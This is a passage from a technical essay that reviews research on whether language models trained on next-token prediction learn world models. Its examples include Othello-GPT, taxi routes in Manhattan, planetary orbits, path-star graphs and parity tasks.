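Finzi and colleagues prove that an efficient predictor that fits the forward direction well must violate this equation for at least one x, by a factor that grows faster than any power of n. On such a source, the exact posterior for x given y puts all its weight on one string and gives the lowest possible loss, but no efficient program can find that string, so no network of practical size can learn to produce the posterior.

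A similar asymmetry appeared with eight steps of rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to reverse. Transformers reached the lowest possible loss when predicting the result from the starting row, but consistently fell short of it when predicting the starting row from the result. Earlier studies found a milder asymmetry in natural language, with models predicting English better from left to right than in reverse.

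In a less artificial case, Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games from Lichess, with either the moves followed by the final position or the final position followed by the moves. Deriving the position from the moves only requires tracking the pieces. When the position comes first, the predictor has to infer how the game might have reached it. At larger computing budgets, putting the position first gave higher loss and higher epiplexity. At small budgets there was no difference, probably because the networks had learned only surface statistics that both orders share.

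After brief further training, the two kinds of network solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the one trained with the position first was significantly better at judging which side was ahead and by how much, even though its loss was worse. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to a richer representation of the board. The format may also have helped, since the judging task starts with a position in the same notation, and only the position-first network had been trained to predict anything from a position.

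### When patterns replace the rule

Applying rule 54 step by step requires only a short program, but it takes time. A network that has to predict a distant row directly may not have enough layers to simulate every step. It can still predict well by tracking larger patterns. Rule 54 produces gliders, small shapes that travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A program that recognises the gliders and stores the results of their collisions is longer than the rule, but faster to run.

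Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the row 64 steps ahead. As the computing budget rose, networks that predicted it directly gave shorter total codes, and their epiplexity went up. Other networks wrote out every fourth row on the way to the final one. These did worse at low budgets. Above a certain budget, they gave the shortest code and the estimated epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly.

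More computation alone didn't lead the networks to the rule. Finzi and colleagues supplied the intermediate rows as training targets, and networks that wrote out fewer of them did no better than direct prediction. Human text often leaves out such intermediate steps. Finzi and colleagues describe the drop in epiplexity as uncommon, and expect more computation to reveal more structure in natural data, at least at realistic budgets. Their account of gliders is an interpretation of the measurements, because they didn't check whether the networks represented gliders.

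Chess has the same trade-off between program length and running time. Its rules fit in a few hundred bytes, and a short program that examined every possible continuation would play perfectly but take far too long to finish. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters.

A predictor may even do best by ignoring the mechanism. The three simple Lorenz equations have chaotic solutions, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially. Finzi and colleagues had a language model predict the state so far ahead that small errors would have grown about ten-trillion-fold. Giving the model the starting state made almost no difference to its loss. The model instead learned roughly how often the system visits each part of a butterfly-shaped region, a pattern that isn't obvious from the equations.

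Sutskever claimed that predicting a token well requires understanding the reality that produced it. To reach low loss with limited computation, a predictor may have to learn more than the generator contains, as when the network has to estimate the missing rows of a table. It can also lower its loss by learning something that describes the output accurately but plays no part in producing it, like the behaviour of gliders or the shape of the butterfly. A model of human text may likewise learn regularities in people's behaviour that the writers never noticed, while lacking some of the reasoning the writers used.

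### Does learned structure transfer?

Finzi and colleagues suggest that epiplexity helps explain why some training data produce more broadly useful models, because a network can apply what it has learned to new tasks. For the same computing budget, they estimated more epiplexity in web text than in chess games, and more in chess games than in small images. Over 99% of the information in the images was unpredictable detail, such as exact pixel values. But they stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee transfer to a particular task, because the structure the model learns may be irrelevant to that task.

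Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the link with transfer, which they called "largely untested", in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Two of them had also worked on the original paper. They trained a separate model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a collection of text from varied sources. The correlation between epiplexity and the average score on seven benchmarks was 0.88, but with only five models the evidence is weak (p = 0.05). They also developed a method that chooses training data to increase epiplexity. For models with 1.3 billion parameters, the average benchmark score was 43.3% with this method, 42.8% with the best earlier method they tested, and 42.2% with ordinary sampling.

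The evidence in *PRECOCIAL* (2026) is more mixed. The paper compares 26 programs that generate artificial data for models to train on before they train on text. Programs whose data had more epiplexity tended to lead to lower perplexity (2 raised to the power of the loss in bits) on text later, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The final loss on the artificial data barely predicted this perplexity. But epiplexity was less reliable for choosing between programs from the same search. In two of three searches, a program from the fifth round had more epiplexity than the final program but led to higher perplexity.

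*A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) constructs a case where the dataset that scores higher on a measure of learned structure is less useful for a later task. One dataset had elaborate, highly repetitive patterns but seldom contained the clue needed for the task, while the other had simpler patterns and usually contained the clue. The first dataset scored higher on Li's measure in all three runs, but networks trained on the second did better at the later task in two of them. The argument applies to any measure that ignores the task, including epiplexity. The experiment is weaker evidence against epiplexity, because Li's measure essentially rewarded low loss on held-out data. In the chess experiment, the order that transferred better had the higher epiplexity but would have scored lower on Li's measure.

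## Good predictions without the underlying rules

Two networks can make the same predictions, and so have the same loss, even if one tracks gliders and the other applies rule 54 step by step. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this non-identifiability in *Position* and point out that models can behave very differently even when the KL divergence between them is zero or almost zero.

Suppose every training text consists of As and Bs and follows two rules: the As come first, and there are as many As as Bs. The prompt BBA breaks the first rule, but a network could still satisfy the second by adding one A and stopping. Another network might add Bs forever. Both can have the lowest possible loss, because the source never produces a text that begins with B. Reizinger and colleagues list this kind of extrapolation as one of three abilities that the loss doesn't determine, along with in-context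 learning and how well a network adapts to fine-tuning, which is further training on a new task.

A network has a world model if it represents a domain's states and rules and uses that representation to make predictions. Researchers mostly test for world models using board games, street maps and planetary orbits, where the true states and rules are known.

### A board inside the network

Othello players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A transcript lists only the squares played, so finding the legal moves requires working out the colour of each disc.

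In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Its only input was a sequence of tokens, each naming one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, and it was not given the board or the rules. After training, its top-ranked move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues left out every training game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

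They then fitted probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Two-layer probes misclassified 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network, but linear probes misclassified at least 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, traced the difference to the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and it represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Whether "mine" means black or white depends on whether the move number is odd or even, and a linear probe can't combine the two. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the probe with the new labels succeeds even on a one-layer network.

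Li and colleagues also tested whether the network uses this board. They altered its activations until one disc changed in the probe's output, then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They found 0.12 errors per board on average, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach, with an average of 0.06 errors. Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer.

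This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe. Training on lists of moves produced a representation of the board, and the network's predictions depend on it.

### One board, many small rules

A network could compute the board with one general procedure or with a large collection of special cases. An interim report from 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, favours the second. One rule it identified applies when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This shift is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it.

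The model seems to get from the board to the legal moves in a similar way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, 15 to 18 for each square, and 610 neurons each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Switching off such neurons changed the probability of the corresponding moves. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number, which is useful because corners are never legal in the first few moves.

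Commenters on the report objected that any algorithm might look like a bag of heuristics inside a transformer. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs through many local checks, and its algorithm would be hard to recognise if all the checks ran at once. Updating the board move by move can take 60 sequential steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't work out each board from the finished previous board, because it completes both at the same layer. One commenter thought it plausible that a bag of heuristics is close to the best a network of this shape could do.

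The board and the heuristics are compatible explanations. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account as two steps, in which the network updates the board and then derives the legal moves. Small rules could carry out both steps. The difference between a general rule and many special cases would matter on a larger board, because Othello's rule for trapping discs would still apply on a ten-by-ten board, but a list of patterns for particular squares wouldn't cover the new squares.

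The two steps don't account for every prediction, either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so cruder clues may be enough. Yet editing the network's representation of the board still changed the predicted moves in late positions, which suggests that the network uses both the board and a shortcut.

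Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Mistral, on Othello games. They concluded that all seven learn the layout of the board, partly because the models' internal features closely matched one another. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model had an error rate below 0.1% on the next move. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when a model had to produce two moves in a row. A program that had the board and the rules would be no more likely to make an error on the second move than on the first.

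*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Yehezkel Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) argues that probing for a board also has a more basic limitation. A board is specific to one game, and finding one in a network doesn't explain how the network produces moves or why attention can represent a board. The paper instead interprets attention as a structural causal model, which specifies which variables directly influence which others. For any sequence of moves, its method extracts a causal structure and a confidence score. The researchers trained a network on real Othello games, in which people played to win, and tested it on random legal moves. The network was more likely to make a legal move when the confidence score was high, and where it made illegal moves it had also failed to capture a causal structure. This links good predictions to causal structure in attention, but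 it doesn't show that the structure matches the rules of Othello. An unfamiliar sequence could also disrupt both attention and prediction.

### Telling states apart

The share of legal moves is a weak test of whether a network has the right states. A simple example is a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. A walker starts on square 1 and moves left (L) or right (R) at each step, but can't go left from square 1 or right from square 5. This system is a deterministic finite automaton, which means it has a finite number of states, and the current state and the next token determine the next state.

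Squares 2, 3 and 4 have the same legal next tokens, L and R, so telling square 2 from square 3 requires looking further ahead. Of these two squares, only square 3 allows LL and only square 2 allows RRR. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, if an automaton has no redundant states, then for any two of its states there is a continuation that is legal from only one of them. Sequences that lead to the same state, such as R and RRL, allow exactly the same continuations.

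Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built two tests on this theorem in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They first proved that a network that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence also allows exactly the legal sequences. But a network can be almost perfect on the next token even when its states are very different from the right ones. Their example is a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until every column is full. A predictor that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the board, but its moves are all legal on more than 99% of possible boards, because a move is illegal only when its column is full.

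The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are valid after one but not the other. In both tests, the network allows a token if it gives it a probability above 1%.

### Routes through Manhattan

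Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to transformers trained on directions for taxi trips in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from "noisy" routes that would be shortest if the streets had slightly different lengths, and a third from random walks. All three predicted a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and linear probes recovered the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

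In the detour experiment, each turn the network chose had a fixed chance of being swapped for a random legal turn, and the network had to continue the route from there. The last four columns of the table show how many of the resulting routes were valid.

| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction recall | No detours | 1% chance | 10% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
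| Noisy shortest | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk network's routes, using real streets wherever possible. The map had streets that ran in a different direction from their labels, and flyovers that crossed over other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate, the map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one.

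Part of the failure on shortest routes follows from the objective. The best possible predictor of shortest routes gives almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so under the 1% rule many real streets would appear closed. A trip with a random detour is also rarely a shortest route, so the training loss barely constrains what a network predicts after a detour. The objective explains the compression scores less well. Two taxis at the same corner with the same destination have the same shortest remaining route, however they got there, yet the network usually allowed them different continuations.

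Random walks include many more kinds of trip, and the network trained on them handled detours far better, although it failed half of the compression tests. Model size alone doesn't explain its advantage, because the network trained on noisy shortest routes also had 1.5 billion parameters, but the random-walk network did have more training data.

The same contrast appeared in Othello. Li and colleagues' network trained on random games passed both tests and kept making legal moves after detours. Their second network, trained on championship games, failed both tests and failed at the first detour. The best evidence for a world model in Othello therefore comes from a network whose training data covered the game unusually well. Human text is probably more like championship games, since people write with a purpose and never produce most of the texts that grammar and logic would allow.

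Large language models also did badly on versions of these tests that used puzzles about where three people are sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were consistent with them. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its training included more than next-token prediction.

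Changing the training objective has helped only a little. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, repeated the shortest-route experiment with networks that predicted up to eight tokens ahead. They also tied each prediction to the vector the network later computed from the true tokens. The compression score rose from 0.108 with ordinary training to 0.143. With a 1% chance of detours, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%.

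### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also covers much else. The gravitational force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂, a distance r apart, is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained to predict orbits would get as far as Newton.

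A transformer with 109 million parameters was trained to predict planets' positions in simulated solar systems. The training data came from 10 million simulations, each with up to ten planets, which recorded every planet's position once a week or once every six months. Each coordinate was divided into 7,000 bins, and each bin became a token. After training on 20 billion of these tokens, the transformer made predictions on new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999.

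Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to output the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. After training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 simulated systems, they described the network's predictions using symbolic regression, an automated search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five different samples of solar systems and got a different law each time.

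| Sample | Force is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these formulas contains both masses, and three leave out the distance. For comparison, the same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to a simple method that had the true masses, positions and velocities and predicted forces from the most similar examples.

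The search does not show that the network contains these formulas, because it returns its best fit even when no short formula fits well. But if the network had been using Newton's law to predict forces, the search should have found a formula close to it, as it did for the comparison method.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. No predictor could work out that mass from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two of the true forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. For that network, the search returned m₁ / eʳ, which is still wrong.

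In a smaller test, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions from five orbits and about 2% of the forces, without saying what the numbers represented. The models' estimates of the missing forces were mostly poor. These were leading models in mid-2025, but much stronger ones have appeared since.

### What a network generalises from

Predicting forces tests a network on only one quantity. Vafa and colleagues developed a more general method, the inductive bias probe, which tests whether a network generalises from the true state when it has only a few examples of a new task.

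For the corridor, the method starts by giving each square a random label, 0 or 1. The researchers fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the square it ends on, and then look at the labels it predicts for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the same trained network each time. A network that generalises from the walker's position should give the same label to sequences that end on the same square. When the squares differ, the labels should agree only about as often as chance would produce. This gives two scores:

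respecting state = P(same label | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same label | different states)

Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model. (Their corridor also has a token for standing still.)

In the five-square corridor, every network's top prediction was always legal, but the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM did better, with 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, although 99.9% of its top moves were legal. An untrained transformer scored 0.84 for distinguishing boards, so next-token training made it worse at this. The other four kinds of network tested also became worse at it.

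The networks tended to merge states that have the same legal next tokens. The transformer scored 0.46 at distinguishing different Othello boards with the same legal moves, and 0.63 at distinguishing boards with different legal moves. All five kinds of network showed this gap in both Othello and the corridor. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had exactly the right legal moves. As with beliefs that give the same next-token prediction, merging such states doesn't have to raise the loss.

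The Othello version is a harsh test because a network with a perfect board inside it would naturally treat two boards that differ by one disc as similar, but the random labels make them unrelated. Boards with the same legal moves probably also resemble each other in other ways, which could account for part of the gap. On more natural tasks, next-token training helped a great deal. A transformer with this training predicted which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for one without it. This fits with Li and colleagues' and Nanda and colleagues' results: the network represents the board and uses it to choose moves, but doesn't necessarily generalise from the whole board when it has only a few examples of a new task.

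### Ellipses or forces

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) argued that the orbit network failed for reasons that simple changes can fix.

Liu and colleagues first examined the vectors that represent the 7,000 coordinate bins. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network has to learn the order of the bins from data. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. The recovered layout was roughly right, but a circular orbit appeared as a blurry cloud. Liu and colleagues argue that a network can't compute the force without accurate distances. Yet this network predicted positions extremely well, so it must have had precise information about them in some form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that its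 map might be nonlinear.

Using fewer bins improved the map. In experiments with simple waves, the error shrank with more training tokens D and grew with the number of bins V, roughly as

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

so halving the number of bins cut the error by about 60%.

Another way to preserve the layout is to feed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers and train the network to minimise squared error. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network continued from its own predictions, often sending the planet into the sun or off to infinity. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training made the network much more stable. With the best amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size tested.

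The improved network still didn't learn Newton's law. With up to 100 positions as context, probes recovered the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces with an R² of only about 0.9. The network had apparently learned Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

Liu and colleagues then limited the context to the last two positions. Over a short time step Δt,

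next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration · Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and gravity provides the acceleration. With this restriction, the results reversed, and probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 but the ellipse with only about 0.9.

This shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent gravitational forces from positions alone, so Vafa and colleagues' result doesn't reveal a general limit of transformers. But Liu and colleagues' problem was easier, because they simulated one planet at a time around a star whose mass never changed, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' data the star's mass varied, and two positions wouldn't be enough to determine the acceleration.

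Liu and colleagues also used a different kind of evidence, from linear probes instead of tests of how the network generalises to a new task. By the formula above, each component of the acceleration is roughly a weighted sum of three positions, and the network receives two of these and predicts the third. A linear probe might therefore recover much of the force from any network that predicts well from two positions. The probes also recovered the strength of the force, which is better evidence because it isn't a weighted sum of positions.

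Liu and colleagues also concede that longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, which they attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise. The network used Kepler's ellipses when it had the full history, and the researchers obtained Newton's forces by withholding information that improved its predictions. They limited the context to two positions because they already knew that Newton's laws need only the current position and the previous one. They also chose to use continuous coordinates and add noise. Training to minimize the loss wouldn't have produced any of these changes by itself. They conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a world model.

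Kepler described a planet's orbit as an ellipse, with a rule for the planet's speed along it. For a single planet and a star, this description gives the same positions as Newton's law, so no amount of data on such orbits could show that one is more accurate than the other. Their predictions would differ if the planets pulled noticeably on one another, because the orbits would no longer be exact ellipses. Vafa and colleagues left those pulls out of their simulation because they are so small, so nothing in the network's training data favored Newton's law.

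## Rules that training on prediction fails to find

The orbit network could predict well without Newton's law. In other cases, a network needs the rule to reach the lowest possible loss on fresh data, but training still doesn't find it.

### Teacher forcing

Models are trained with teacher forcing, which means they predict each token from the true tokens before it, even where they would have written something else. When a model generates text, it has only its own earlier output to continue from.

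Teacher forcing, which trains a network to predict each token from the actual text so far, doesn't change the optimum, because the chain rule conditions each next-token probability on that same text. But Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that teacher forcing can keep a network from reaching the optimum, because the earlier tokens it is shown may give away what it was supposed to work out.

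### The path-star task

Their example is a map of one-way links called a path-star graph. Several arms lead out from a start node, and each arm is a simple chain. The network receives the links in shuffled order, then the start and the goal, which is the last node of one arm. It must write out the path between them. Suppose the arms are

12 → 40 → 7 → 33 → 5 and 12 → 61 → 28 → 90 → 16

and the goal is 5. The problem is easy to solve backwards. Only 33 leads to 5, only 7 leads to 33, and only 40 leads to 7, so the first step must be to 40.

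Under teacher forcing, however, the network is given 40 before it has to predict 7. It can find the link that begins with 40 and copy the node at the other end, then predict 33 and then 5 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

The shortcut doesn't work for the first step. A network that guesses among d arms there loses log₂ d bits, which is 1 bit for two arms and 2.3 for five, while the best predictor loses nothing. So the loss rewards the rule, but only once the network has all of it, because naming the first node takes a chain of look-ups and one wrong look-up makes the answer no better than a guess. If the network could use any of ten operations at each step, there would be 1,000 combinations for going back three nodes and 10¹⁸ for going back 18. The network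 could have learned these look-ups one at a time from the later nodes, since 33 is one step back from the goal and 7 is two. But once it predicts those nodes with the shortcut, they provide no further training signal. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the search is much easier if a network tends to repeat the same operation, because there are then only ten possibilities to try.

They trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba on 200,000 graphs of each shape, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. With ordinary training, no model did noticeably better than picking an arm at random. The table shows the results for GPT-2 Large.

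| Arms | Nodes on the path | Random choice | Ordinary training | Teacherless training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested for the shortcut by giving the networks a random first node. On graphs with up to ten arms, the networks followed that node's arm to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

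Teacherless training replaces the revealed path with dummy tokens, so the network has to predict every node from the map alone. GPT-2 Large learned the nodes nearest the goal first, as one would expect if it was working backwards. But when trained from scratch this way, the small transformer solved only the easiest graphs and Mamba solved none. Writing the path backwards worked in far more cases, because each node then has only one possible predecessor.

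GPT-2 Large also did no better than chance when it had to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to copy. The first step is therefore hard to learn even without interference from the shortcut, and the shortcut removes the help that the other nodes could have given.

### What makes the task learnable

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, proved that an ordinary transformer can represent a solution, so the failure is not due to a lack of capacity. Small transformers also learned the task in every run when the links of each arm stayed together in order and the query came before the map. This training result is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network can then find the first node by counting back a fixed number of places from the goal.

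Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, later solved the shuffled version with teacher forcing. One successful change was to pick the goal from anywhere along the arm during training. If the goal is 7, finding the first node takes a single look-up, and the network can build up from such easy cases to whole arms. Training on graphs of mixed sizes, hiding some of the revealed nodes, and training on certain branching trees each helped too. Some of these changes leave the shortcut fully available, so Frydenlund concludes that the networks had lacked easier versions of the same problem. All the methods became less reliable as the graphs grew.

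Bachmann and Nagarajan had conjectured, but did not test, that the same thing happens with fiction. A novelist may plan the resolution before writing the conflict, but a model trained with teacher forcing sees the conflict first and can fit the resolution to it without learning to plan. Frydenlund, who did not test stories either, doubts that the problem extends to complex tasks, because such small changes removed it from this task.

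Caution is also needed because Bachmann and Nagarajan computed the loss only on the path, whereas pre-training computes it on every token. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, found that ordinary transformers failed when the loss covered only the path. When it also covered the map, they exceeded 95% accuracy on most graph shapes, given up to 50 million different examples. Predicting the map may teach a network how the links join up, since most nodes appear in two links.

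Even so, 50 million examples is 250 times as many as Bachmann and Nagarajan used, and the puzzle is simple. Diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, needed far fewer because they started at the goal and worked backwards. They lost this advantage when they had to predict only the first node. Trainin and colleagues also found that the ordinary transformers improved in two jumps with a long plateau between them, and that the first jump came just when the diffusion models solved the task. They think the networks first learned single links and then used them to learn longer chains. If so, following single links, which lets a network avoid learning the rule, is also a step towards learning it.

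Changing the objective can help as well. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the token after next as well as the next one. On graphs with two arms, these transformers reached 100% accuracy with 500,000 examples, while those trained only on the next token stayed at 50% with every amount of data tested. The networks still generated one token at a time, so the difference came entirely from what they had learned in training. In a simplified two-layer transformer, the extra prediction gave the first layer its own training signal to attend to the goal, and the second layer could then find the node leading to it. Teoh and colleagues, who train transformers to predict their own next internal vector, also report close to 100% accuracy on every path-star graph they tried.

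Huang, Zhou and colleagues then used trees that branch at every step, so that the next node can never be worked out from the previous one alone. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger networks, but training to predict further ahead still usually did better. The gap was largest on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the network has to choose true or false for each variable so that a whole formula is true. Networks trained on next-token prediction solved 10.4% of these puzzles, compared with 87.5% for networks trained to predict seven tokens ahead.

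### Parity and rare worked solutions

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Changing any single bit changes the answer, so a network that uses only 49 of 50 bits does no better than a coin flip. According to Frydenlund, one can rewrite parity as a path-star problem in which the network has to predict only the first node, so this problem is at least as hard as parity.

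Parity becomes easy if the network writes down the running answer after each bit. For 1011, the running parities are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and each depends only on the previous parity and the current bit. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on texts of which a share q gave the running parities and the rest gave only the final answer.

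With 50 bits and q at 25%, the networks quickly learned to write correct long answers, and did so about a quarter of the time. They never learned to give the short answer directly, and were still guessing it after about 12.8 million examples. A perfect predictor would do better by one bit on each short text, or 0.75 bits per text on average. This is a large reward, and a shallow transformer can compute parity, but the number of examples needed to learn it from final answers alone seems to grow exponentially with the number of bits.

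If the network always writes its most probable token, its accuracy is only 50%. The long answer starts with the first bit of the input, and so does half of the guessed short answers, so that bit is the most probable first token, with probability (1 + q)/2. The network then either continues or stops:

P(continue) = 2q / (1 + q) and P(stop) = (1 − q) / (1 + q)

Stopping is more probable than continuing whenever q is below one third. At q = 25%, stopping has probability 0.6 and continuing has 0.4, so the network writes one bit and stops. In the experiments, accuracy jumped from chance to nearly perfect when q was about one third.

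Reinforcement learning fixed the problem after very few examples. In STaR, the simplest method tested, the network generates answers and then trains on the correct ones with the ordinary next-token loss. Its long answers are almost always right and its short ones are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. One round raises the share of long answers from 25% to 40%, which is past the threshold. Starting from 1%, it takes six rounds. The network learns to use, every time, a procedure that next-token training had already taught it, but it never learns to compute the parity directly.

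This works only under certain conditions:

- Worked solutions can be rare, but their share must not shrink exponentially as the number of bits grows.
- The network must have learned from them before reinforcement learning starts. When Tsilivis and colleagues switched too early, answers grew longer but weren't always right.
- The proofs are for a chain of simple linear predictors, with a reward that checks every step. The evidence for transformers is experimental.

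Next-token training eventually succeeded without help for 11 or 12 bits. But networks trained on 7-digit multiplication, with worked solutions in 10% of the texts, never learned the long method, so reinforcement learning could not strengthen it.

### How little a deduction can be worth

In both of these tasks, the missing rule is worth a large part of a bit or more in every text. Many kinds of understanding are worth far less. A deduction that saves one bit once in 10,000 tokens lowers the average loss by

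1 / 10,000 = 0.0001 bits per token

and identifying the murderer in Sutskever's detective story, at 2.3 bits in 100,000 tokens, lowers it by 0.000023. A habit of spelling or punctuation that saves a hundredth of a bit on every token is worth 100 times as much as the first deduction and over 400 times as much as the second.

Such a small saving is hard to detect in a measured loss. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3 bits, and we treat the tokens as independent, the average over a million of them has a standard error of 0.003 bits, 30 times the saving. Even the best models could also be missing many such deductions. The extrapolation from public models' losses put the best of them about 0.045 bits per byte above the entropy of text. At four bytes per token, that is 0.18 bits per token, as much as 1,800 separate deductions would save if each saved this amount.

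But a network may still learn a rule that reduces the loss only slightly. Over ten trillion tokens of training, the deduction would come up a billion times, and networks memorise facts that occur much less often. The path-star results suggest that the size of the reduction matters no more than whether the network can learn the rule in stages, each lowering the loss a little.

### Equal loss, different abilities

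If an important ability can lower the loss only slightly, models with the same loss should sometimes differ in what they can do. Xie and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM that had nearly equal losses but very different accuracy at in-context learning.

Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found differences between models that appeared only after further training. They pre-trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. They then fine-tuned each model on 12 tasks. For one billion-parameter model, the usual setting of 0.1 gave the lowest pre-training loss, but 0.3 gave the best average result on six reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. In most of their other comparisons, the best setting for later tasks was also higher than the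 best setting for loss.

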